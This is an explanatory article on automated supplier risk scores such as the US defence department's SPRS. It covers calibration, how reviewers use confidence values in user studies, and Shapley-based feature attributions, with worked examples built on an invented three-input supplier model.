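# Explaining automated supplier and risk scores: meaningful reasons and bare confidence values

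## Scores, recommendations and the people who review them

An automated risk score is a number that a computer model gives to a case, usually to estimate the probability of a bad outcome. Lenders score loan applicants, fraud teams score card payments, and buyers score the companies that supply them. Often, software turns the score into a recommendation, and a human reviewer accepts or rejects it and is accountable for the decision. A reviewer who sees only the score has little basis for deciding except trust in the model. Research on what else to show reviewers is part of explainable AI, the field that develops methods for making a model's outputs understandable to people. Most of its experiments with reviewers use fraud cases, credit files or census data. Suppliers have received far less attention. *Enabling explainable artificial intelligence capabilities in supply chain decision support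 making* (2024), a literature review, describes the combination of explainable AI and supply chains as little investigated. Findings from the other fields may therefore not hold for suppliers.

### From records to a decision

A score begins with records such as invoices, delivery dates, court filings and inspection reports. Someone decides which records matter and turns them into inputs, such as the share of orders that arrived late. A model then combines the inputs into one number, using weights set by experts or fitted to past cases. If the score crosses a threshold, the software recommends an action. Finally, a person reviews the recommendation, and may have information that was not included in the model.

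The US Department of Defense (DoD) runs such a process and makes most of it public. Its Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS) collects delivery, quality and contract records from government databases, and NSLC Portsmouth's *SPRS Evaluation Criteria Manual* (2024) explains how the scores are calculated. Ten factors, including delivery performance, suspected counterfeit parts and official requests for corrective action, add or subtract points, and the total is the company's score. A high score means low risk. Most records count for less each day and stop counting at three years. The system then ranks the companies and gives each a colour, from blue for the top 5% through purple, green and yellow to red for the bottom 5%. Because the colours depend on rank, a company near a boundary can change colour from one day to the next even if its score stays the same.

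The score does not bind the contracting officer, the official who awards the contract. *Subpart 204.76* of the department's purchasing rules requires the officer to consider supplier risk where SPRS holds an assessment, but lets the officer use discretion in doing so. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* (2026) kept this duty in the rewritten rules that took effect on 17 February 2026. Ignoring SPRS altogether is risky. The law firm Bradley (2025) reported that the Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints from losing bidders, upheld one because officials had not done the required analysis of price risk, a companion measure in SPRS.

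Someone has to choose where to set a threshold, because neither the data nor the model determines it. Thresholds are needed partly because staff are limited. The OECD, writing about fraud checks on public grants, notes that auditors can review only a limited number of cases. *Explainable AI and Fuzzy Linguistic Interpretation for Enhanced Transparency in Public Procurement* (Cernăzanu-Glăvan and Bulzan, 2025) shows how much the choice matters. It uses about 4.3 million EU contract notices to model whether the winner came from the buyer's own country, which is not supplier risk, but thresholds work the same way. About 90.3% of the contracts went to local firms. The model classified 75.2% of the test cases correctly at the usual threshold of 0.5 and 91.3% at 0.1387, but calling every winner local would have done nearly as well as the higher figure. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to setting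 the threshold. A buyer also has to weigh the cost of a needless review against the cost of an unforeseen failure.

### What supplier scores try to predict

"Supplier risk" covers several different problems, of which insolvency is the classic example. Dun & Bradstreet, a large seller of business credit data, uses its *D&B Failure Score* to estimate the likelihood that a company will, within twelve months, seek legal relief from its creditors or close without paying them in full. The score's inputs include the company's age, net worth, lawsuits and payment record. The firm's Delinquency Predictor Score is broader because it also counts severe late payment, which Dun & Bradstreet defines as having at least 10% of one's dollars more than 90 days past due.

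*What if?* (2024), an article on machine learning in supply chains, describes models that use order data from aerospace, shipping and pharmaceuticals to predict whether goods will arrive on time. The European Commission's *What is ARACHNE?* describes Arachne+, a tool that scores projects, contracts and contractors for risks of fraud, conflicts of interest and irregularities in EU spending. From the 2028–2034 budget onwards, member states will have to supply it with data. The Council of the European Union notes that Arachne identifies contractors susceptible to these risks but does not assess anyone's individual conduct, so a flag justifies further checks but does not establish guilt.

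Cyber attack risk also has its own ratings, and some vendors combine these with other risk ratings into one score. IHS Markit's *Get immediate indications of cyber, credit, country, and sustainability risk* advertises a single indicator on a 100-point scale. A reviewer who receives only the combined score cannot tell whether to call the supplier's finance director or its IT department.

The scored company often has the most to lose. Dun & Bradstreet warns that a poor Failure Score can bring harsher loan terms and lost contracts, and it sells its reports, including the supplier rating, to anyone. US defence suppliers have somewhat better protection. The *Notice on the Use of the Supplier Performance Risk System* (2023) gives them access to their own assessments and directs them to a way to challenge a rating, and SPRS keeps negative quality records out of the calculation for the first 14 days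 so that the supplier can dispute them. Inaccurate scores also hurt buyers when a supplier fails without warning or a false alarm drives a good one away.

### An invented supplier

The following supplier and its model are inventions, small enough for a reader to check every step by hand. A buyer wants to know how likely a supplier is to fail badly on a contract within the next year. The model has three inputs, each either 0 or 1. L is 1 if the supplier often delivers late, P is 1 if it pays its own creditors late, and C is 1 if it is in a high-risk country. The formula is:

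log-odds = −3.0 + 1.0L + 1.2P + 0.5C + 0.8LP

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and negative log-odds mean a lower one. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) converts log-odds *x* back into a probability. The last term, 0.8LP, applies only when late delivery and late payment occur together. In this made-up example, the combination is a worse sign than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because a company with both problems is running out of cash.

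The invented supplier has all three marks against it. Its log-odds are −3.0 + 1.0 + 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.5, and its score is 0.62. The buyer refers every supplier above 0.40 to a reviewer, who decides whether the contract goes ahead. With three yes-or-no inputs there are only eight kinds of supplier:

| Marks against the supplier | Log-odds | Score | Referred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.0 | 0.05 | No |
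| C | −2.5 | 0.08 | No |
| L | −2.0 | 0.12 | No |
| P | −1.8 | 0.14 | No |
| L and C | −1.5 | 0.18 | No |
| P and C | −1.3 | 0.21 | No |
| L and P | 0.0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| L, P and C | 0.5 | 0.62 | Yes |

The country raises the score in every case and never once decides whether a supplier goes to the reviewer.

### What the reviewer has to find out

One way to learn what an explanation should contain is to collect the questions people ask. For *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed 20 designers who worked on AI products and compiled a bank of typical user questions. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) describes interviews with nine doctors and research nurses about what they would need to ask a system that predicts adverse events in health care. Neither study involved buyers, so any list for supplier review borrows their approach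 but isn't supported by their evidence. A sensible list for the invented supplier has five questions: how likely is the bad outcome, how reliable is that estimate, what facts did the model use, are those facts true, and what would change the result?

The score gives only the likelihood of failure, and only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 62 in 100 suppliers with a score of 0.62 fail. Many real scores are not probabilities. *Subpart 204.76* defines supplier risk as a probability, but SPRS produces a point total and a colour. Red means that a company ranks near the bottom, not necessarily that it is likely to fail, since even a pool of very dependable suppliers has a bottom 5%.

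Reviewers also cannot tell from a score how reliable it is, because 0.62 looks the same whether the model drew on thousands of similar companies or on six. Dun & Bradstreet gives 30 October 2026 as the release date of a new version of its US Failure Score, and estimates that about 70% of scored American businesses will change risk class as a result. It adds that a change does not necessarily mean anything bad has happened to the business. Any such score evidently depends in good part on the choice of model and data sources.

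The invented model uses only L, P and C, and what it leaves out can matter more. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. The invented model likewise has no input for a wealthy new owner, so a reviewer who has heard of one must take that into account themselves.

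The facts behind a score may also be old or missing. The mark for late payment may rest on a two-year-old credit report, and a zero can mean either that the supplier pays on time or that nobody has any data. SPRS has a convention for missing data. It gives a company with contracts but no scored records a green rating with an asterisk in place of a number, which NSLC Portsmouth describes as neutral.

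Recalculating the score with different inputs partly shows what would change the result. Without the late payments, the invented supplier's score drops to 0.18 and the referral disappears; in a safer country, it drops to 0.50 and the referral stands. However, *What if?* observes that models can predict a delay accurately without identifying its cause, which leaves the practitioner to find it. Paying its bills promptly would lower this supplier's score, but might not make its deliveries any more punctual.

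### Readable models and black boxes

Anyone can see what the invented model used by looking at its formula. The SPRS score can be read the same way, though it takes a manual and some patience. Rudin defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated for any human to follow or a commercial secret. Secrecy alone can therefore make a purchased score a black box. Dun & Bradstreet's description of its Failure Score names some inputs and the direction of each one's effect but gives no weights, so a buyer cannot recompute the score.

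The usual remedy for a black box is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Rudin thinks this is the wrong remedy for high-stakes decisions. She is mainly concerned with explanations that use a second, simpler model to imitate the first. She argues that if the imitation were perfect, the original would be unnecessary, and that since it is not perfect, it must be wrong somewhere. An imitation that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reviewer does not know which cases those are.

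Her argument is strong against explanations that imitate the model, but weaker against those that claim less. Suppose the buyer could run the invented formula without seeing it. If they set P to 0 and ran it again, they would get 0.18, so it would be correct to say "without the late payments the score would be 0.18". That statement would still be incomplete, because it leaves out the country and the way late payment and late delivery reinforce each other. A post-hoc explanation can be accurate within limits, and the reviewer needs to know those limits.

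Rudin calls the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth for structured data with meaningful inputs, which is what most supplier records are. In her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data. She also reports that a model of three rules, using only age and past crimes, predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. On the EU tender data, however, Cernăzanu-Glăvan and Bulzan found that a complex model built from many decision trees beat logistic regression, the same type of model as the invented one, on all their main measures. Buyers who build a score from a few dozen inputs should at least try a readable model first and see how much accuracy it loses, though those who rent a score from a vendor seldom have that option.

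### Two ways a reason can fail

Suppose the score comes with the reason "referred because the supplier is in a high-risk country". This misreports the model, since the country never determines whether the model refers a supplier. Such errors arise easily when a separate method produces the explanation. If suppliers in high-risk countries also tend to pay late, an imitation of the model can predict its referrals quite well from the country alone. Rudin sees the same mistake in a well-known analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted its own model to the scores, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, but the formula is secret, so Rudin cannot confirm this. The reason given for the supplier's referral lacks faithfulness, the technical term for how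 accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually used.

Now suppose the reason is "late delivery together with late payment of creditors". That reports the model correctly. But the credit file has confused the supplier with another company of a similar name, and the supplier in fact pays on time. P should be 0, the score should be 0.18, and no reviewer should have seen the case. A better explanation method would not help, because the explanation was faithful and the fact was false. Errors of this kind need not be rare. COMPAS needs more than 130 items of information, and Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain at least one error. (With independent errors the figure is about 73%.)

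The two failures need different checks. Usually only the developer or an auditor can check whether a stated reason matches what the model did, while the supplier is often best placed to check a stated fact against the record. One failure can also hide the other. If the stated reason is the supplier's country but the real cause was a mistaken payment record, a reviewer will check the country, find it correct, and confirm the referral without examining the payment record.

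## What a confidence value tells a reviewer

Reviewers often see only a number labelled "confidence" beside a recommendation. The number gives them no facts to check. They can use it only if they know what it measures, but the label can refer to at least four different things.

### Four numbers with one label

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) uses "confidence" for the estimated probability of the outcome, which for the invented supplier is its score of 0.62. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) uses the same word for the probability of whichever outcome is more likely. At 0.62 the two numbers are the same, because failure is the more likely outcome. But a supplier with no marks against it scores 0.05, so the model predicts that it will not fail, with a confidence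 of 0.95. A reviewer who reads "confidence 95%" as the risk of failure would reject the supplier least likely to fail.

Confidence can also mean a range around the estimate. *Determine and explain confidence in predicting violations on inland ships*, a Delft master's thesis by Bakker, illustrates this with *The Economist*'s model of the 2020 American presidential election. The model gave one candidate a 97% chance of winning and, with 95% confidence, between 259 and 415 electoral votes. A narrower range means a more precise estimate. A supplier's score of 0.62 might come with a range of 0.58 to 0.66 or of 0.20 to 0.90, and a reviewer should treat the two very differently.

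Language models can describe their own certainty in words when asked. But Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* that some models give wrong answers very confidently.

When there are only two possible outcomes, a reviewer can work out the probability of the likelier one from the probability of failure, by subtracting from 1 if necessary, but can't calculate the range from 0.62 alone.

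### Calibration

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez define perfect calibration as follows: for every value *b*,

P(Y = 1 | score = *b*) = *b*

Here Y = 1 means that the bad outcome occurs, so 62% of the suppliers that score 0.62 should fail. No real score manages this exactly, and the usual measure of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a developer sorts past cases into bands by score, finds the gap in each band between the average score and the share of cases with the bad outcome, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more cases:

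ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / N) × |*f*ₖ − *s*ₖ|

Band *k* contains *n*ₖ of the N cases. Their average score is *s*ₖ, and the share that failed is *f*ₖ. If the score is the probability of the more likely outcome, *f*ₖ is instead the share of predictions that were correct.

Suppose the buyer has records of 200 past suppliers, which for simplicity all had one of three scores:

| Score | Suppliers | Failed | Share that failed | Gap |
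|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 7 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.18 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.62 | 50 | 26 | 0.52 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.04. The average error is only four percentage points, but the buyer refers only suppliers above 0.40, and their scores are ten points too high. A buyer should therefore ask for the error among referred cases as well as the overall figure. The error among referred cases may not be very precise, because with 50 suppliers, chance alone can easily produce a gap of several points.

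Good calibration also doesn't make a score informative. In these records 43 of the 200 suppliers failed, so a model that gave every supplier 0.215 would have an ECE of zero but would be useless for choosing between them.

### Two suppliers with the same score

The buyer has no data about a second invented supplier. As a precaution, the software fills the empty delivery, payment and country fields with 1, the risky value. The log-odds are 0.5 and the score is 0.62, the same as for the first supplier.

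The first supplier has a record of late deliveries and late payments, so the reviewer should find out whether it is running out of cash. For the second, the reviewer should first get some records, because with complete data its score could be any of the eight the model can produce, from 0.05 to 0.62. But nobody can tell the two suppliers apart by the number alone, and a range calculated from the filled-in values would also be the same for both. The American defence department's SPRS at least puts an asterisk beside companies with no scored records.

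Missing data could also explain the gap in the table. Suppose that 40 of the 50 suppliers at 0.62 had three genuine marks against them and 25 of those 40 failed, very close to what the model predicted. The other ten had empty fields, and only one of them failed. The buyer could correct the calibration by changing 0.62 to 0.52. The new number would be right for the 50 suppliers overall, but too low for the 40 and much too high for the ten.

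### Whether seeing the confidence helps

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a confidence value helps people decide when to rely on a model. They recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to guess whether someone in the 1994 American census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, they judged 40 more. For each of these, they made a guess, saw some information from the model, and then chose whether to submit their own answer or the model's. They earned five cents for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one. Half the participants saw the model's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five levels of confidence so that participants often saw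 cases where the model's confidence was low.

People used the confidence values sensibly, but the final answers were no more accurate with the values than without them. Those who saw the values chose the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, and if anything less often when it was below 60%. Those who did not see them relied on the model about equally at every confidence level.

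Zhang and colleagues think this happened because people and the model found the same cases difficult. On their own, the participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. When its confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so deferring to it helped them little. When its confidence was low, they had good reason to doubt it but no better answer. A warning about the model can help reviewers only if they know something the model leaves out.

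The researchers tried to create that situation by withholding marital status from the model for half the participants and telling them so. This made no significant difference to how much they relied on the model, but the model's accuracy had only dropped from 84% to 83%, so knowing marital status gave them little advantage. A buyer who has just toured a supplier's factory may have a much bigger advantage, but the experiment doesn't show how much that would help.

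Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment in which nine new participants saw a bar chart of how much each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. They compared this group with nine people who had seen the model's confidence and nine who had seen neither. The charts did not help people distinguish reliable predictions from doubtful ones, nor did they improve accuracy. A reader could in principle spot a doubtful prediction by noticing that the bars in each direction nearly cancel out. The researchers suspect that participants instead checked whether the longest bar made sense. That bar was often marital status, which is a plausible reason for a high income whether the model's confidence is high or low. However, groups of nine can reveal only large effects, so this is weak evidence that explanations fail, especially for supplier decisions.

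### When the confidence is wrong

Zhang and colleagues had checked that their model was well calibrated. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper in the AAAI-26 conference proceedings, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues studied misleading confidence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. After a first attempt at each puzzle, participants received advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. The advice came with high, medium or low confidence, stated in words. On eight puzzles, the confidence was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. On seven it was the reverse, and on five it was medium. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where confidence matched the advice's correctness, but by only 2 points where it was reversed.

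Misleading confidence values led people to accept wrong advice and reject correct advice more often. When participants had the right answer and the advice was wrong, they gave up their answer 14 times for every 100 times they kept it if the advice came with low confidence, and 46 times if it came with high confidence. Accepting a model's recommendation when it is wrong is called overreliance. When participants were wrong and the advice was right, they kept their wrong answer about 54 times for every 100 times they corrected it if the confidence was high, and about 630 times if it was low.

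The 20-point gain probably overstates the benefit of ordinary calibration. High confidence on the eight puzzles always meant a right answer, so participants could practically read the solution from it. Even when a score of 0.62 is perfectly calibrated, 38 of every 100 suppliers that receive it do not fail. The puzzles also came in a fixed order, and some sets may have been harder than others.

Participants rated the advice slightly more useful when the confidence fitted it, at 2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale, and Fregosi and colleagues take this as a sign that they may have sensed when the confidence was misleading. Li and colleagues tested this directly by having 126 people identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60% for one group (underconfident), 70% for another (well calibrated) and 80% for the third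 (overconfident). Only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem, and most thought the confidence about right. The AI's help also raised their accuracy less, by 6.5 points with the underconfident AI and 7.2 with the overconfident one, against 11.9 with the well-calibrated one.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and showed them during practice which answers were right. This time about three quarters recognised the problem. But they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as good as before, and rejected more of its correct advice. Their results did not improve significantly. A buyer who discovers that a vendor's scores are ten points too high would probably do better to correct the scores than to warn reviewers.

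A few bad experiences can also make people too wary. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet up to ten cents on whether an AI had answered a question correctly. The questions were fictional, so players had little besides the AI's stated confidence to guide them, and they learned the result after every bet. One group saw five confident wrong answers in a row near the start. They bet 5 cents on average and judged the AI correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that saw no such errors. Their bets stayed lower during the 45 well-calibrated questions that followed. Five correct answers with low confidence reduced trust less. Supplier reviewers rarely get feedback like this because a failure may take a year to show. They are probably more like the people in Li's first experiment, who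 did not notice anything wrong.

However, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) showed that exaggerated confidence values can sometimes lead people to better decisions. Fregosi and colleagues accept this result but think exaggerating confidence is risky where mistakes have serious consequences.

### Why a calibrated number can still mislead

That odd result partly led Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez to question whether calibration is enough. In their account, a reviewer has a view of the case before seeing the score, possibly based on facts the model lacks. They assume that a rational reviewer who finds two suppliers equally worrying before seeing the scores will never treat the one with the higher score more leniently. They prove that in some situations nobody who follows this rule can make the best decisions, even if the score is perfectly calibrated and the reviewer's own view is a sensible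 guide to risk.

The invented suppliers can show how this happens. Suppose the buyer has calibrated the score for the 50 suppliers at 0.62 by changing it to 0.52. Another 50 suppliers score 0.50, and 25 of them fail. The reviewers are relaxed about the ten companies with missing records because they know them from earlier contracts. They are also relaxed, with less justification, about 20 of the suppliers at 0.50.

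| Score | Reviewer's own view | Suppliers | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Relaxed | 20 | 9 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | Worried | 30 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 0.52 | Relaxed | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.52 | Worried | 40 | 25 | 0.63 |

If the buyer wants to approve only suppliers with a failure risk below 0.40, the reviewer should approve the ten relaxed cases at 0.52 and reject the 20 at 0.50. So between two suppliers that seem equally sound, the reviewer should prefer the one with the worse score, which nobody would guess from the scores alone. Each score is right on average for all the suppliers that have it, but wrong for those about which the reviewer has a particular view.

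Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score aligned if this conflict does not arise, so that risk never falls when both the score and the reviewer's own worry stay the same or rise. One way to achieve this is multicalibration, which calibrates the score separately within each of several groups, here the levels of the reviewer's own confidence. The software would ask for the reviewer's view first and then show the figure in the last column of the table, which would remove the conflict. In this example, the buyer could get much of the benefit with less effort by telling reviewers which records are missing.

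The evidence that alignment matters in practice is promising but limited. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed the judgments of 471 people on four tasks. People with AI help did better than the AI alone only on the best-aligned task, recognising cities. Other differences between the tasks might explain this result.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65, after seeing 21 of the cards and then the AI's confidence. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design, and the researchers chose which cards people saw to vary how well its confidence aligned with their own. When people's first guess was poor, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points. Adjusting the AI's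 confidence to suit people in the worst-aligned group helped by only about 2 points, so this known remedy recovers little of the loss.

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) argue in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that alignment should also make a score easier to learn from. With an aligned score, a reviewer needs to learn only one cut-off for each view they might hold, such as "when I am relaxed, approve anything below 0.55", rather than the right decision for every combination of view and displayed number. They assume that people find out what happened whichever way they decide, but a buyer who turns a supplier away never learns whether it would have failed.

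### Explaining the confidence itself

If people struggle to use a bare confidence value, one option is to explain where it comes from. Bakker tried this with the Dutch transport inspectorate, which has few inspectors and at least 5,000 inland ships to choose from. He trained a model to predict which ships were breaking the rules, then used a technique called conformal prediction to calculate a separate confidence value. The technique measures how unusual a ship would look among past cases if it were breaking the rules, and how unusual it would look if it were not. Confidence in the model's prediction is high when the opposite answer would make the ship look very unusual.

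Bakker then used SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs, to find which facts raised or lowered the probability of a violation and which raised or lowered the confidence in the prediction. The two explanations differed noticeably. Information about refuelling and the ship's owner, for instance, counted for more in the confidence than in the probability.

In the user study, 31 employees of the inspectorate, 12 of them inspectors of inland ships, each decided whether to inspect each of 20 ships. They saw explanations of the model's probability for ten ships and of its confidence for the other ten. They made the right decision 58.3% of the time with probability explanations and 59.1% with confidence explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would have done better by always agreeing with the model, which was right about two thirds of the time. When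 the model was wrong, they caught the mistake only 28.0% of the time with probability explanations and 26.5% with confidence explanations.

Participants found the two kinds of explanation about equally useful overall. They rated explanations of the confidence higher than the other kind when the model was wrong (3.26 against 2.96 on a five-point scale) and lower when it was right (2.90 against 3.19). Bakker concludes that such explanations may suit models that are often wrong. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from one of several ways of splitting the results. An inspector at work also doesn't know which predictions are wrong. No group saw the confidence value without an explanation, so the study cannot show whether explaining it helps. The written comments suggest that some participants had trouble understanding the explanations: one found the refuelling figures hard to interpret,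 and another could see no connection between the listed facts and the prediction.

An explanation of this kind would not by itself help the second invented supplier. Once the software has put a 1 in each empty field, the supplier looks the same as a company with three genuine marks against it, so a method that compares it with past cases would give both suppliers the same confidence for the same reasons. The buyer would have to record which values were missing and show that record to the reviewer.

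## Feature attributions: dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attributions give each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the score. The bar charts in Zhang's second experiment and the explanations that Bakker gave the Dutch inspectors were both feature attributions. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes them as close to a default for explaining complex models in credit risk management. They appeal to reviewers because the input with the largest number gives them an obvious first record to check. But the numbers depend on choices that the bar chart does not show.

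### The Shapley value step by step

Most of these methods build on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its players. When applied to a model, the inputs are treated as the players and the output as the winnings.

The calculation starts with a value function, v(S), which gives the model's output when only the inputs in the set S are known. The invented model cannot run with an input missing, so unknown inputs need substitute values. Suppose these come from a supplier with none of the three problems. The log-odds are then −3.0 with no inputs known, −2.0 with only late delivery known, 0.0 with late delivery and late payment known, and 0.5 with all three known.

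Next, the inputs go in one at a time, and each gets credit for the change it makes. The order matters. Late payment adds 1.2 if it goes in before late delivery but 2.0 if it goes in after, because it then also brings in the extra 0.8 for the combination. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

| Order | Delivery | Payment | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, payment, country | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
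| Delivery, country, payment | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Payment, delivery, country | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Payment, country, delivery | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Country, delivery, payment | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Country, payment, delivery | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | **1.4** | **1.6** | **0.5** |

*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives this description along with the equivalent formula:

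φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of input *i*, M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S go in before *i*. With three inputs, that share is 1/3 when S is empty or holds both other inputs, and 1/6 when it holds one. For late delivery, taking S as empty, payment alone, country alone and then both, the formula gives

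φ = 1/3 × 1.0 + 1/6 × 1.8 + 1/6 × 1.0 + 1/3 × 1.8 = 1.4

The contributions always add up to the model's output minus a baseline, which is the output when nothing is known. Here 1.4 + 1.6 + 0.5 = 3.5, the difference between the output of 0.5 and the baseline of −3.0. Only the Shapley value has both this property and three others that Merrick and Taly (2019) name in *The Explanation Game*. An input that never changes the output gets nothing, two inputs that always contribute equally get equal amounts, and if a game is the sum of two games, each input's contribution is the sum of its contributions in those two games.

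These numbers are easy to overinterpret. Paying on time would lower this supplier's log-odds by 2.0, not 1.6, because it would also remove the extra 0.8 for the combination, half of which was credited to delivery. The country gets 0.5 even though it never changes whether the model refers a supplier, because an attribution divides up the size of the score without taking the threshold into account.

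The attributions also depend on the scale. If the same calculation uses probabilities, payment gets 26.5 percentage points, delivery 23.7 and country 7.3, which add up to the rise from 4.7% to 62.2%. A reviewer who sees "1.6" beside a score of 0.62 needs to know that the two are in different units.

### SHAP and LIME

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the inputs. Three inputs have eight subsets, but 30 have more than a billion. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is now the usual way to calculate Shapley values for models. SHAP normally takes its stand-in values from many past cases, called the comparison group or background distribution, and averages the results.

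Lundberg and Lee offer several shortcuts. One, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a sample of input sets and fits a linear regression to the outputs. They show how to weight the sets so that the regression's coefficients are Shapley values. If a model is a weighted sum of its inputs and the inputs are independent, sampling is unnecessary because each input's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average in the comparison group.

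LIME, proposed by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains one prediction at a time by fitting a simple model that imitates the complex one near that case. The software creates many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the complex model on them, and fits a short linear formula to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. The coefficients of that formula are the attributions. Rudin's objection to imitations applies here, because the formula may be wrong even close to the case. Lundberg and Lee add that LIME sets its weights by rule of thumb, so its attributions need not add up to the model's output. The copies are also altered at random, so a second run can give a different explanation.

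### The choice of comparison group

Suppose the buyer instead compares the supplier with its whole pool of suppliers, rather than with one with no problems. In this pool, 90% deliver late, 20% pay late and 50% are in high-risk countries, and the three problems occur independently. The average log-odds in the pool are −1.47, which leaves less to divide: 1.97. Payment gets 1.57, country 0.25 and delivery 0.15.

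Late delivery has dropped from second place to last, although neither the model nor the supplier has changed. Nearly everyone in the pool delivers late, so late delivery hardly distinguishes this supplier. Merrick and Taly identify this as a general effect, in which common values get too little credit when the stand-in values come from typical cases.

This could easily mislead a reviewer. If the supplier began to deliver on time, its score would fall from 0.62 to 0.21 and it would no longer be referred. If it moved to a safer country, it would still be referred, even though country ranks higher than on-time delivery.

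Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, list the main options. The comparison can be one fixed case, every combination of values in equal measure, the cases in the records, or only those past cases that received a particular result. The last option would let a buyer compare the supplier with those in the pool that the model did not refer. For the invented supplier the options give:

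| Comparison | Payment | Delivery | Country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier with no problems | 1.60 | 1.40 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| All eight combinations equally | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.95 |
| The whole pool | 1.57 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.97 |
| Suppliers in the pool not referred | 1.91 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 2.34 |

All four rows are correct Shapley values. The proof that only one division is fair assumes a value function has already been chosen, and each row uses a different value function. Merrick and Taly recommend reading an attribution as the answer to a question like "why this result rather than that one?" The first row explains why the supplier scores worse than a spotless company, and the last explains why the model referred this supplier and not the others. Reviewers are more likely to ask the second question, but the first row better shows which facts the score depends on. A bar chart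 should at least name its comparison group.

Some comparison groups are poor choices. A fixed case in which every input is zero makes sense for the invented supplier because zero means "no problem". But *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the meaning of zero can be arbitrary, which can make the results counterintuitive. For example, a company with zero employees and zero years in business is a poor standard for a supplier. To save time, software often replaces the comparison group with a few representative clusters. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that this produces attributions relative to a different group, not just rougher estimates of the same numbers.

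### True to the model or true to the data

The three problems in the pool above were independent, which made the score simpler to divide. Correlated inputs require another choice. In a pool where every supplier delivers late, half pay late, and the late payers are exactly the ones in high-risk countries, the average log-odds are −0.75, which leaves 1.25 to divide.

The marginal, or interventional, version of the Shapley value fills in unknown inputs without regard to the known ones. Payment gets 1.0 and country 0.25, in proportion to their effects in the formula. The conditional, or observational, version uses the known inputs to infer the unknown ones. In this pool, anyone who knows the supplier's country also knows that it pays late, so the two inputs carry the same information and get 0.625 each. Delivery gets nothing in either version.

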